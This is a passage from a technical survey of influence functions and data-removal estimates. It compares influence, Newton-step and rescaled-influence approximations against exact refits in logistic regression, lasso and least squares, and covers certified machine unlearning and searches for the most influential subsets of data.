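Random removals can do the same when the model has many features. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) study normally distributed features whose number p grows in proportion to n. They prove that the probability of a finite fit existing approaches 1 when p/n is below a certain threshold and 0 when it is above. The threshold is ½ when the labels are balanced and unrelated to the features, and it falls as the labels become more lopsided or more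 predictable.

Removing data raises p/n, the ratio of features to points. If 90% of the labels are positive and unrelated to the features, the threshold is 0.255. A model with five points per feature has a ratio of 0.2, safely below the threshold. Removing a random 30% of the points raises the ratio to 0.286, and a finite refit almost certainly doesn't exist. In simulations with 4,000 points and these label proportions, Candès and Sur found a finite fit in every run with a ratio below 0.24 and in no run with a ratio above 0.28. At a ratio of 0.286, a larger sample makes the failure more certain, because the transition narrows like 1/√n.

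These are limits for large n. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) bounds the probability that a fit exists in finite samples. When n is small compared with Bd, this probability is below exp(−c·max(√d, d/B²)) for some constant c, where d is the number of parameters and B is the signal strength.

Checking for separation is much easier than predicting it. Candès and Sur check for a separating hyperplane with a linear program. Running this program on the kept points before trusting any estimate would detect all of these cases.

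### Removing every point that identifies a parameter

In the earlier rare-feature example, 100 of 1,000 points carry a feature, and its coefficient depends only on those points. If we remove all 100 and there is no penalty, every value of the coefficient fits equally well, as with the two identical points.

In this case the series stays finite and predicts no change at any order. The carriers alone determined the coefficient, so their gradients sum to zero at the fit. Lowering their weights together leaves the coefficient at 1.95 for every t below 1, and at t = 1 it becomes arbitrary. The same happens in any convex model whose loss on the kept data is completely flat in some direction.

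The result of retraining then depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent leaves the coefficient at zero if it starts from zero, and at 1.95 if it starts from the old parameters. In the second case the prediction of no change is correct, but the retrained model keeps a coefficient that came entirely from the deleted data, which is a poor outcome if the purpose was to delete that data.

### Medians and the lasso

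The median minimises the sum of |θ − x|, which has a kink at every data point and no curvature anywhere else, so there is no Hessian to invert. The median of the whole numbers from 1 to 101 is 51, and removing the top 20 lowers it to 41. Along the weight path, the median moves in ten separate jumps and is constant between them, so every derivative at t = 0 is zero and a series built from those derivatives would predict no change.

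The second derivative of the expected loss over a large population can replace the missing curvature here. The expected loss is smooth even though each point's loss is not, and its second derivative at the median is twice the density of the data there. Using this value gives half a unit per removed point in this example, or −10 in total, which is exactly right because the data are evenly spaced. On real data, someone has to estimate the density.

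The lasso replaces the ridge penalty with a multiple of the sum of absolute coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The usual extension of influence functions differentiates only the non-zero coefficients and holds the others at zero. Suppose that 100 values sum to 90 and the objective is ½ times the sum of (θ − x)² plus 100|θ|. The penalty weight of 100 exceeds the sum of 90, so θ̂ = 0. Removing 25 values that sum to −35 leaves 75 values that sum to 125, and the refit is (125 − 100)/75 = 0.33. If the 25 values are removed gradually, with t the fraction of their weight removed, the coefficient stays at zero until t = 0.29. Every derivative at t = 0 is therefore zero, and a series built from them misses the change.

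Wilson and colleagues show that this problem can also arise when a single point is removed. They construct a one-parameter lasso for which the extended influence estimate of the leave-one-out cross-validation score has an error of order 1/n, compared with 1/n² for smooth problems. Smoothing the kink isn't always enough, since they find an error of the same order for a penalty whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps.

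To fix this, they approximate only the loss by a quadratic and keep the penalty exact, which they call a proximal Newton step. This restores the 1/n² rate if the loss is smooth and the objective has enough curvature. In the example above, using the kept points' Hessian gives the exact refit, 0.33. Using the full-data Hessian gives 0.25, so the coefficient leaves zero but is still off by a factor of 1 − α.

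In a test on lasso-penalised logistic regression with 150 points and 151 parameters, the earlier Newton extension had a relative error above 100% for small penalties, while the proximal version stayed much closer to exact cross-validation. The proximal version still needs curvature, and on a gene dataset, halving the penalty raised its average relative error from under 2% to about 14%.

### What a penalty repairs

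With any positive ridge penalty, a convex problem has exactly one finite refit, so the path is smooth to the end. In the example with one mismatched point among 100, setting λ = 1 gives a predicted change of 0.193 and an actual change of 0.210.

How much else the penalty repairs depends on whether λ grows with n. Return to the rare feature, with 95 of every 100 carriers removed:

| Penalty | Error factor at n = 1,000 | Error factor at n = 100,000 |
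|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 at both sizes | 7.3 | 19.6 |
| λ = n/100 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

A fixed penalty matters less as n grows, because the data's curvature grows with n while the penalty's does not. In Giordano and colleagues' averages, the penalty contributes only λ/n, so it cannot guarantee a single μ that works for all n. A penalty proportional to n keeps the average curvature above a constant everywhere, so the curvature assumption holds uniformly, even for logistic regression.

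Increasing the penalty with the sample size still does not make the estimate consistent at fixed α. The factor in the table stays at 7.3 instead of falling to 1. A penalty that grows in proportion to the data also keeps pulling the coefficients towards zero, however large the sample. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite a result that the best penalty for test performance is of order d/n per data point, where d is the number of parameters. That makes λ of order d in total, so for a model of fixed size, a well-tuned penalty shrinks relative to the data as the sample grows.

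### Doing without strong convexity everywhere

Several later analyses use weaker assumptions than a curvature bound over a whole region chosen in advance. Wilson and colleagues do not restrict the parameters to a compact region. They show that a strongly convex objective is enough to keep the fits bounded, which covers ridge-penalised logistic regression over all parameter values. Unpenalised logistic regression still needs the restriction.

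A more specific idea is to limit how quickly curvature can change relative to its own size. A loss is pseudo self-concordant if its third derivative satisfies

|∇³ℓ[u, u, w]| ≤ R · (uᵀ∇²ℓ u) · ‖w‖

for all directions u and w. For logistic regression, R can be the length of the longest feature vector. Moving the parameters by a distance s then changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most e^(Rs), so a short move cannot destroy it, even if it vanishes far away. In the example with the mismatched point, R is 1 and the Newton step has length 1.01. The kept points' curvature falls from 0.98 to 0.36 along that step, close to the largest drop that the inequality allows.

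Fisher, Liu and colleagues, in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, use this property to show that influence estimates from a sample converge to their population values. The squared error falls like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. They prove a similar result for the largest predicted effect of removing any fraction α of the data, with an extra factor of 1/(1 − α)². Neither result compares the estimate with a refit, so neither guarantees that the estimate is accurate for large removals. Fisher and colleagues hold the total weight fixed, as Basu and colleagues do. In the logistic regression with 900 positives and 100 negatives, the estimate with total weight fixed is −0.909 for removing half of the positives, while the refit gives −0.693. If the sample grows in the same proportions, both numbers are stable, so the gap between them remains.

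Rubinstein and Hopkins compare the Newton estimate with the refit, and they prove that the refit exists instead of assuming it. Earlier versions of the theory that required curvature only near the refit were somewhat circular, because the refit's location is unknown until it is computed. Their theorem needs curvature only in a ball of radius r around the Newton estimate, which is known. Let m be the smallest curvature of the kept loss in that ball, and let h be the largest change in the kept Hessian along the Newton step, multiplied by the step. If h/m < r, the kept loss has a minimum within h/m of the Newton estimate.

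Like the proof of Koh and colleagues' bound, this proof starts from the gradient at the end of the Newton step, which is at most h in size. Moving a distance s away from that point adds at least ms to the outward slope. The loss must therefore be rising beyond s = h/m, so its minimum in the ball lies within h/m of the end of the Newton step. If the loss on the kept data is convex, this minimum is the refit.

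For the balanced logistic regression with half of the positives removed, the Newton estimate is −0.667. With 1,000 points, h is 12.9, and m is about 164 for a ball of radius 0.08. The theorem guarantees that the refit is within 0.079 of the Newton estimate, and the true distance is 0.026. This bound is the same at every n, so it covers removal of a constant fraction but does not show that the error vanishes. No radius satisfies the condition with the mismatched point, which is correct because no refit exists. No radius satisfies it when 90% of the positives are removed either, although that refit does exist.

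The theorem does not need the loss to be convex outside the ball. For a non-convex loss, it still proves that a local minimum lies near the Newton estimate, but retraining may reach a different minimum.

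## How the error scales with group size, sample size and number of parameters

If we remove a random tenth of the training data and the model has a fixed number of parameters, the influence estimate stays about 10% too small however large the sample is, while the relative error of the Newton estimate shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The Newton estimate loses this advantage for large coherent groups, and both estimates get worse when the number of parameters grows along with the data.

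### Rates for logistic regression

Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how both errors depend on k, n and the number of parameters d for an unpenalised logistic regression with d independent, normally distributed features. They assume that the coefficient vector that best fits the whole population has length of order 1, so the predicted probabilities are not all near ½ or all near 0 or 1. The labels do not have to follow a logistic model. Both k and d must be much smaller than √n. For a million points, √n is 1,000, so the proofs cover only removals of well under 0.1% of the data.

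The following rates then hold with high probability, up to constant factors and powers of log n:

| | Random group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the actual effect | √(kd)/n | (k + √(kd))/n |
| Error of the Newton estimate | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Gap between the influence and Newton estimates | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + √k·d^1.5)/n² |
| Relative error of the Newton estimate | √(kd)/n | (k + √(kd))/n |
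| Relative error of the influence estimate | (k + d)/n | (k + d)/n |

The last two rows divide the errors by the size of the effect. In the worst-group column, the largest error and the largest effect may belong to different groups. The influence estimate's error can also be smaller than its worst-group entry when k exceeds d, because the two parts of the error can then cancel.

Each point's feature vector and a typical gradient both have length about √d. The gradients of k random points have unrelated directions, so their sum has length about √(kd). The training loss has curvature of order n in every direction, and dividing by it gives an effect of √(kd)/n. Choosing points whose gradients all have the same sign along one direction adds k to the length of the sum.

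The Newton error is roughly the third derivative times the square of the step, divided by the curvature, as in the earlier bound on the refit gap. The third derivative and the curvature are both of order n, so their factors of n cancel and the error is of the order of the step squared. The relative error is therefore of the same order as the step, and the Newton estimate is most accurate for removals that barely move the parameters.

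The gap between the two estimates is exactly H⁻¹C(H − C)⁻¹g, where C is the group's own Hessian. Each inverse contributes a factor of 1/n, and g contributes √(kd). The group's curvature, summed over all directions, is about kd. It is spread over min(k, d) directions, so the size of C is about max(k, d).

For random groups, the Newton estimate is therefore more accurate by a factor of about (k + d)/√(kd). With d = 100 parameters and k = 10,000 removed points, that factor is about 10. When k and d are similar, the rates give it no clear advantage. For the worst groups, the advantage is √(d/k) when k is below d, and it disappears when k is larger.

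The proof also shows that, whichever points are removed, the refit lies further out along the original coefficient vector than the Newton estimate, because the Newton step ignores how the kept points' curvature changes. The earlier logistic regression with 900 positives and 100 negatives follows the same pattern, although it has no Gaussian features. Its original coefficient is 2.20. With half of the positives removed, the Newton estimate is 1.29 and the refit is 1.50.

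### Putting in a constant fraction

Removing a fraction α of the data means k = αn, which is far outside the range the proofs cover. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the random-group rates still hold when k and d are both at most some constant fraction of n. Under this conjecture, the relative errors would be √(αd/n) for the Newton estimate and α + d/n for the influence estimate. If d is fixed, the Newton error would go to zero like 1/√n as n grows, while the influence error would go to α.

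The sample mean agrees with this, since its influence estimate misses a fraction α of the effect and its Newton estimate is exact.

When the removed group is a fixed fraction α of the sample (k = αn), the rates give both estimates a relative error of order α for the worst groups, independent of n. In the balanced logistic regression, for example, the Newton error stayed the same at every sample size.

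Rubinstein and Hopkins tested random removals on 65,536 synthetic points and on film reviews, both described by 512 features. The Newton estimate was substantially more accurate than the influence estimate in both tests, especially for larger removals. These tests go beyond the theorem, since √65,536 is only 256. The table below gives the conjectured rates for the synthetic data without their constants, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

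| Random points removed | Influence estimate, (k + d)/n | Newton estimate, √(kd)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 6,554 (10%) | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| 16,384 (25%) | 25.8% | 4.4% |

For badly chosen groups, the conjectured Newton error includes an extra term of k²d^1.5/n³, which a single kept point can cause. A feature vector of length √d contributes d^1.5 to the third derivative along its own direction. An adversary can align the Newton step with that direction by deleting points that resemble the kept one. When k is a constant fraction of n, the extra term outgrows the others once d exceeds about n^(2/3), or 10,000 parameters for a million points. The argument is heuristic, and removing a random group is unlikely to align the step with one kept point.

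### When one point holds much of the curvature

In the first row of that table, the influence estimate has a relative error of d/n even when only one point is removed. This error is negligible with thousands of points per parameter, but it is ½ with two points per parameter.

The reason is the point's leverage, which averages d/n when the model is fitted without a penalty. With two points per parameter, a typical point supplies half of the curvature in its own direction. In models with few parameters, only unusual observations supply that much, such as the year 1951 in Cook's employment data.

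### Rescaled influence

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed a correction for leverage. They calculate the Newton estimate for removing each point by itself and add up the results over the group. This takes little computation because the correction only involves one point at a time.

For logistic regression this takes one line of algebra. Write r for the predicted probability minus the label and c for p(1 − p), so that the point's gradient is rx and its Hessian is cxxᵀ. Its leverage is h = c·xᵀH⁻¹x. Multiplying the Hessian without the point by H⁻¹x gives

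(H − cxxᵀ)H⁻¹x = x − hx = (1 − h)x.

Applying the inverse of H − cxxᵀ to both sides and multiplying by r gives

(H − cxxᵀ)⁻¹(rx) = H⁻¹(rx)/(1 − h).

The left side is the Newton estimate for removing the point, and the right side is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h. Rescaled influence for a group is the sum of these corrected estimates:

sum over the group of (influence of point i)/(1 − hᵢ).

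The n corrected scores do not depend on the group, so one can compute them once and add up the scores for any subset, as with ordinary influence. Computing each leverage takes one extra product with H⁻¹. The same shortcut works whenever a point adds curvature in only a few directions.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence in the experiments described earlier, which removed between 0.1% and 5% of the points from five datasets. It closely matched the refits and the Newton estimate in nearly every case. It also ranked the groups of cat and dog images correctly, which ordinary influence had not. It was less accurate on a set of 1,600 sound recordings with 512 features, and on the smallest subsamples of the film reviews.

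They also added one mislabelled test image to the training set of a model that classifies images as trucks or cars, and predicted how deleting it would change the model's output for that image. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the effect, and rescaled influence came much closer. The correction fits this case best because only one point is removed.

### The k² bound and its limit on k

The theorem for rescaled influence compares it with the Newton estimate, not with the refit. For convex losses, the two predictions for a target f differ by at most

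k² η (1 + 2R)(ε + RBδ), provided that k ≤ 1/(2δR).

R is the largest value of 1/(1 − h) over the training points, and B is the largest gradient, measured relative to the Hessian. The other three constants measure overlap: δ is the largest cross-leverage between two different points, ε is the largest effect of one point's influence on the fitted value at another, and η is the largest overlap between a point's curvature and the gradient of the target.

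The factor k² comes from the number of pairs of removed points. Removing one point changes the curvature that determines the effect of removing each of the others, and rescaled influence omits these changes. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound them one pair at a time and add up the bounds. The limit on k ensures that enough curvature remains in every direction after all k points are removed.

For the 100 ratings with mean 11, suppose the annotator gave 14 every time and everyone else gave 10. Then R = 1.01 and δ = 0.01, and the theorem allows up to 49 removals. For the removal of the annotator's 25 ratings, it bounds the difference at 0.62, and the true difference is 0.24. If the data grow in the same proportions, neither the bound nor the true difference approaches zero, because k² grows as fast as the overlaps shrink.

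In the rare-feature example, any two of the 100 carriers also have a cross-leverage of 0.01, so the theorem again covers the removal of at most 49 points, not 95.

The theorem is most useful when there are many parameters and the points are unlike one another. Rubinstein and Hopkins work through least squares with Gaussian features and a constant ratio of d to n, using rough estimates of the overlaps. The limit on k is then about n/√d, and the relative difference between the two estimates is about k√d/n. With 10,000 points and 2,500 parameters, the limit is about 200 points, or 2% of the data. They calculate that the earlier theorem of Giordano and colleagues requires k to be below about n/d² in the same setting, which is less than one point in this example. The new limit is much larger, but it still excludes any constant fraction of the data once d is large enough.

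### Interactions that rescaling leaves out

Rescaled influence accounts for how removing each point reduces the curvature in that point's own direction, but it omits every term that involves two different points. For squared loss, it equals the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects, and that sum was hardly more accurate than the influence estimate for the annotator's ratings.

Similar points are the obvious problem, but the missing terms also add up when the points are unrelated. Take least squares with Gaussian features, 1,000 points, 500 parameters and no penalty. Every point has a leverage of about ½, so rescaled influence doubles every contribution. Random-matrix theory gives the range of curvature shares for a random group:

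| Random points removed | Range of curvature shares | Factors needed | Factor in rescaled influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 1.4 to 3.5 | about 2 |
| 250 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 15 | about 2 |
| 400 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 1.01 to 99 | about 2 |

Any two of these points have a cross-leverage of only about 0.016, but a group of 250 contains over 31,000 pairs. Removing more than 500 points leaves fewer points than coefficients, so the refit no longer has a unique solution.

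Rubinstein and Hopkins later added a second correction, which multiplies the whole sum by n/(n − k). This equals 1/(1 − α), the factor in the first-order term when the total weight stays fixed. The result, which they call doubly rescaled influence, is still a sum of stored scores apart from one multiplication. Under the same assumptions as their other rates, the relative difference between rescaled influence and the Newton estimate is about (k + √(kd))/n for random groups. If that rate also holds at k = αn with d fixed, the difference tends to α, as it does for ordinary influence. The second factor removes the part proportional to k and leaves √(kd)/n, which matches the Newton estimate's own error.

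For the annotator, doubly rescaled influence gives −1.010, close to the true −1. But the common factor assumes that the group accounts for its proportional share of the curvature in every direction. In the earlier film and book example, removing 60 of 100 ratings, only four of them for films, changed the film average by −0.5. Rescaled influence gives −0.462, and the second factor turns this into −1.154. For the 95 carriers of the rare feature, the two factors together give 1.12, far short of the 20 required.

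The published tests of rescaled influence remove at most 5% of the data, where the common factor is only 1.05. A 5% error would be hard to see in a scatter plot of predicted and actual effects, so the good agreement in those tests is weak evidence of how accurate the predictions are when a quarter of the data is removed.

### Repeating the Newton step

A second Newton step is an alternative to correcting the influence scores. It starts at the first Newton estimate and uses the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the kept points there. Close to the minimum of a smooth loss, each Newton step roughly squares the error. With a fixed number of parameters and a starting error of order k/n, K steps leave an error of order (k/n)^(2^K). For k/n = 0.1, this is about 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two, up to constants.

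The logistic regression with 900 positives and 100 negatives shows the same acceleration at a much larger fraction. Removing half of the positives takes out 45% of the data:

| Newton steps | Distance from the refit | Share of the actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.216 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.013 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.00006 | 0.008% |

These distances are the same at any sample size, so for a constant fraction a further step does what more data cannot.

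Newton steps square the error only once the estimate is close enough. Removing 90% of the positives gives a refitted coefficient of −0.11, but successive Newton steps give −2.54, 3.37 and −11.97, and the swings keep growing. Shortening the steps whenever the loss fails to fall prevents this. Each step also needs a new Hessian, so after two or three steps the method is ordinary retraining from a good starting point.

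### Why one step can fail in high dimensions

Researchers who study machine unlearning have worked out how many Newton steps are enough when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample size. Their results seem contradictory unless "enough" is defined carefully, because an update can be very close to the refit and still reveal the deleted data. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) describes a linear regression in which one coefficient is exactly zero if a certain record is absent. An approximate update may leave that coefficient tiny but nonzero, which reveals that the record was once there.

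Certified methods therefore add enough random noise to make the update hard to distinguish from a refit with the same kind of noise. A larger approximation error requires more noise, which makes the predictions worse. A method takes enough steps if the noise it requires does negligible harm to predictions as n grows.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that one Newton step is not enough in the proportional regime, even for deleting a single point, but two steps are enough for any bounded number of points. They also worked out how many steps larger groups need, provided the group size grows more slowly than n^(1/3).

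*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for the same kind of model, proving that one step is enough for groups that grow more slowly than n^(1/4) divided by a power of log n.

The difference comes from how the two papers define "hard to tell apart". Zou and colleagues require the probability of every possible outcome under the update to be within a factor of e^ε of its probability under the noisy refit. They achieve this by adding a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−C‖b‖). If the approximation error has length τ, shifting the noise by that error changes its density by a factor of at most exp(Cτ), so C = ε/τ is enough. But in p dimensions, this noise has an average length of p/C = pτ/ε.

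Pandey and colleagues instead require that telling whether a released model came from the update or from retraining be at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with slightly different means. Gaussian noise with a length of order √p·τ/ε can meet this criterion. It cannot meet the stricter criterion at any length, because the ratio of two shifted normal densities has no upper limit. With 10,000 parameters, the noise of Zou and colleagues is about 100 times as long as this Gaussian noise.

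That factor of √p determines whether one Newton step is enough. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that when points are deleted one at a time, the error is about 1/√n after one step and 1/n after two. The paper scales the features so that each feature vector has a length of about 1, so noise of length L changes a prediction by about L/√p. With p proportional to n, one step followed by the longer noise changes predictions by a constant amount. The change goes to zero for one step with Gaussian noise, or for two steps with either kind.

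The Newton estimate can therefore still predict the refit well, even though a single step fails in the analysis of Zou and colleagues. When k = 1 and d is proportional to n, the conjectured rate √(kd)/n gives a relative error that still falls like 1/√n. The influence estimate has a relative error of about d/n, which does not shrink as n grows. Neither paper covers removing a constant fraction of the data at once. With a million points, n^(1/3) is 100 and n^(1/4) is about 32.

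### The price in accuracy on new data

For large removals with few parameters, a result on the best achievable accuracy puts these errors into perspective. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, study the excess risk, which is the expected loss on new data above the lowest possible value. They allow an adversary to choose the m points to delete. Retraining from scratch then has an excess risk of order

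1/n + (m/n)².

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second arises because the adversary can skew the remaining sample. For example, deleting the m largest of n numbers shifts the mean by an amount of order m/n.

No method that meets the e^ε criterion can achieve an error below 1/n + (m/n)²·exp(−2ε/(d + 2)), up to a factor that depends on how much the curvature of the loss varies. With d = 100 parameters and ε = 1, the exponential is 0.98, so retraining is nearly optimal. A noticeable gain requires ε to be comparable to d, which is a very weak guarantee for the people whose data is deleted.

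A Newton step followed by noise has an additional excess risk of order d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴). The error of one step is of order (m/n)², the noise is about d/ε times as long, and the additional risk is the square of the noise length. When 10% of the data is removed and ε = 1, the second term of the retraining risk is 0.01 and the additional risk is d²/10,000. The two are equal at d = 10 parameters, and at 100 parameters the additional risk is 100 times as large. By the same reasoning, if the steps converge, a second Newton step would reduce the error to order (m/n)⁴ and keep the additional risk below 0.01 for up to about 1,000 parameters.

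These figures leave out constants, and the theory assumes that each point's loss curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Pandey and colleagues point out that ridge regression violates this kind of assumption when d is proportional to n, because each point gets only 1/n of the penalty.

### One large removal or many small ones

Deletion requests usually arrive over time, and each may trigger an approximate update that starts from the result of the previous one. If the updates are Newton steps, their errors mostly don't accumulate, and removing data in many small groups can be far more accurate than removing it all at once.

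In the logistic regression with 900 positives and 100 negatives, there are several ways to remove 450 positives:

| Procedure | Distance from the final refit |
|---|---|
| One Newton step for all 450 | 0.216 |
| Ten batches of 45, one step each | 0.003 |
| 450 single deletions, one step each | 0.000002 |

Each Newton step uses the full gradient of the remaining points at the current parameters. This gradient reflects the latest deletion and any error left by the previous step, so the new step corrects for both. Only the error from the last deletion remains. Summing influence scores or leave-one-out estimates from the original fit does not correct for earlier errors, because nothing is recalculated as points are removed.

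Deleting points in small steps also helps where repeated Newton steps from the original fit diverge. Deleting 810 of the 900 positives one at a time, with one Newton step after each, gives a result within 0.00001 of the refit. But 810 steps take far more computation than one careful refit at the end, so the sequence is only worthwhile if someone needs the intermediate models.

Shang and colleagues prove a version of this in high dimensions, where the number of parameters is a fixed fraction of n and the deletions can remove any fixed fraction of the data short of all of it. With one Newton step per deletion, the distance to the exact refit stays below about 1/√n throughout the sequence, up to powers of log n. With two steps per deletion, it stays below about 1/n. The parameters move by a distance of order √n over the whole sequence, so the relative error is very small. If the conjectured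 rate applies, a single Newton step for the whole removal would leave a relative error of about √(kd)/n, which is constant when k and d are both proportional to n.

The number of steps rises when the noise feeds back into the calculation. Some rules require the operator to discard the noise-free parameters and start each update from the last published, noisy model. A guarantee may also have to cover the whole sequence of published models, since an observer could compare them.

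| Starting point for each update | Guarantee for each model separately | Guarantee for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free parameters | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Last published model | 2 steps | 3 steps |

For the accuracy targets in their theorems, Shang and colleagues show that fewer steps are not enough in the worst case.

One experiment deleted 300 of 1,200 training points, one at a time, from a ridge-penalised logistic regression with 300 parameters. Each update started from the last published model, and the guarantee covered the whole sequence. At the last deletion, the starting point was on average 2.8 from the exact refit, mostly because of the noise. One Newton step reduced the distance to 0.12, and the final distance was 0.00002. Part of that final accuracy comes from the stopping rule, because the algorithm continues until the gradient is small enough. In a separate test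 on badly scaled data, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed more than the planned three steps.

The theorem assumes a positive penalty, Gaussian features and a deletion order that does not depend on the data. The last condition makes the removed points resemble a random group. It excludes sequences in which all the positive examples are removed first, or in which people decide to delete their data after seeing a published model.

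Kuang and Xia allow deletion requests that depend on earlier releases, but they keep the number of parameters fixed. Their method always takes one Newton step from the original fit to remove all points deleted so far. Its error therefore does not depend on how the deletions were split or ordered, and it grows with their total number, as it would for one large removal. If a request would push the total above a preset limit M, the operator retrains the model exactly.

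Successive errors in this scheme share most of their value because the deleted sets overlap. Kuang and Xia therefore keep the noise from the previous release and add a small amount, just enough to hide the change in the error. With limits that depend only on the number of deletions, the largest noise variance then has the same order as for a single release after M deletions. Fresh, independent noise at every release needs a variance larger by a factor of order M.

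## Groups selected for the largest predicted effect

Some groups, such as one annotator's ratings, are defined before anyone computes an influence score. Others are selected for their effect. To test how fragile a conclusion is, a researcher can search the data for the k points whose removal would change the conclusion most. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, call this group the most influential set. Their examples come from economics, where a study's conclusion often depends on the sign of one regression coefficient.

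Trying every group is rarely possible. A dataset of 400 points has more than a billion groups of four, so at one second per fit the search would take over 33 years.

### Searching by sorting

The influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, so the k points with the largest scores form the group with the largest predicted effect. Broderick and colleagues compute all n scores from one fit, sort them and take the top k. To find the smallest group that flips a coefficient's sign, they add scores from the top of the list until the total exceeds the coefficient's absolute value.

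They then refit the model once without the selected group. If the sign flips, the conclusion is fragile, even if the approximation was poor. If it doesn't, removing another group of the same size might still flip it.

A microcredit trial of about 16,500 households in Mexico found a change in business profit of −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changes the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 changes it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon with about 22,000 respondents, removing around 0.5% of the data flipped the sign for most health outcomes, although most of the original p-values were well below 0.01.

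These removals are tiny. For larger ones, ranking points by predicted effect tends to select groups for which the influence estimate is inaccurate. In least squares with one coefficient and no intercept, removing a point with feature value x and residual r (its label minus the fitted value) lowers the coefficient by a predicted xr/Σx². The point also contributes x² to the curvature, Σx². Points with large predicted effects usually have a large x, so the highest-ranked points contribute a disproportionate share of the curvature.

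If the feature and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the top 1% of points by score account for about 4.4% of the curvature, and the top 10% for about 23%. For squared loss, the relative error equals the curvature share, so the estimate misses about 23% of the effect of removing the top 10%, compared with 10% for a random 10%.

Sorting points by influence score can also miss the group whose removal has the largest effect. Points that dominate the curvature in some direction pull the fit towards themselves, so their residuals and scores are small. Sorting therefore tends to miss groups like the 95 carriers in the rare-feature example.

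### Why the worst fraction still matters in large samples

Broderick and colleagues write the predicted effect of removing the top-scoring fraction α as the product of two factors, noise and shape. The noise is the estimate's standard error multiplied by √n, and the shape depends on how the scores are distributed. At α = 1%, the shape is 0.0266 for normally distributed scores and at most √(α(1 − α)), or 0.0995, for any distribution.

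Neither factor shrinks as n grows. Each score falls like 1/n, but the number of selected points grows like n, and their scores all have the same sign. In a random group, scores of opposite signs mostly cancel. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of the noise, for normally distributed scores:

| Sample size n | Margin of error (95%) | Typical effect of removing a random 1% | Predicted effect of removing the worst 1% |
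|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.0032 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.027 |

With a million points, removing the 1% predicted to shift the estimate most can reverse an estimate that lies 26 standard errors from zero. The effect only has to be small relative to the noise, so this can happen without outliers or a misspecified model. A finding of "no significant effect" can always be reversed in a large enough sample, because removing points can shift the estimate well beyond the margin of error and make it significant.

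The accuracy theorem of Broderick and colleagues builds on the first-order bound of Giordano and colleagues. For small enough α, it limits the error of the linear prediction to C₁α and the actual effect to C₂√α, uniformly over all groups of at most αn points. These bounds suggest but do not prove that the relative error approaches zero as α does. The error bound shrinks faster than the effect bound, but C₂√α is only an upper limit, and the actual effect may be much smaller.

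The theorem also applies as α goes to zero, not as n goes to infinity. At a fixed α, a larger sample does not reduce the worst-case effect, and it generally does not reduce the error in predicting that effect. Broderick and colleagues add that the constants are too loose to use in practice, and that the theorem may require α to be below 1/n, which would mean removing less than one point. Their better evidence comes from refitting without the selected group, which nearly always produced the predicted change.

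### Two points that mask each other

Masking occurs when the effect of one point stays hidden until another point is removed. For example, suppose a least-squares regression with one coefficient and no intercept has twelve data points: five at (1, 3), five at (1, −5), point A at (20, 21) and point B at (20, 19). The fitted slope is 790/810, or about 0.975.

| Points removed | Influence estimate | Sum of exact single-point effects | Actual effect |
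|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.037 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| B | +0.012 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| A and one point at (1, 3) | −0.039 | −0.075 | −0.078 |
| A and B | −0.024 | −0.048 | −1.975 |

If only one of A and B is removed, the other supplies 400 of the remaining 410 units of curvature and keeps the slope near 1. Removing both leaves ten points with a slope of −1.

Sorting points by their scores fails to find the pair whose removal lowers the slope most. Removing B alone would raise the slope slightly, so B ranks below the points at (1, 3), and sorting selects A and one of those points. Refitting without that pair gives a slope of 0.897, which is still positive. Sorting by the exact single-point effects selects the same pair.

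A greedy search removes only the top point, refits the model and rescores the remaining points. With A gone, B has by far the largest score, and removing it flips the sign.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, prove a general version of this. As two points with the same feature value move farther out along a line, the sum of their exact single-point effects tends to zero, but their joint effect tends to a value that is generally not zero.

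### How the search methods compare

Huang and colleagues tested four methods on least-squares regressions in which removing at most 1% of the data can flip a sign. Two methods sort the points once, one by influence score and the other by the exact effect of removing each point alone. For least squares, that exact effect equals the one-step Newton estimate, so summing the effects gives rescaled influence. The other two use the same scores greedily. "Yes" means that refitting without the selected points flipped the sign.

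| Data | Smallest known group | Sorted influence | Sorted exact effects | Greedy influence | Greedy exact effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Narrow main group | 10 of 1,010 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gene expression in mice | 172 of 65,539 | no | no | yes | yes |
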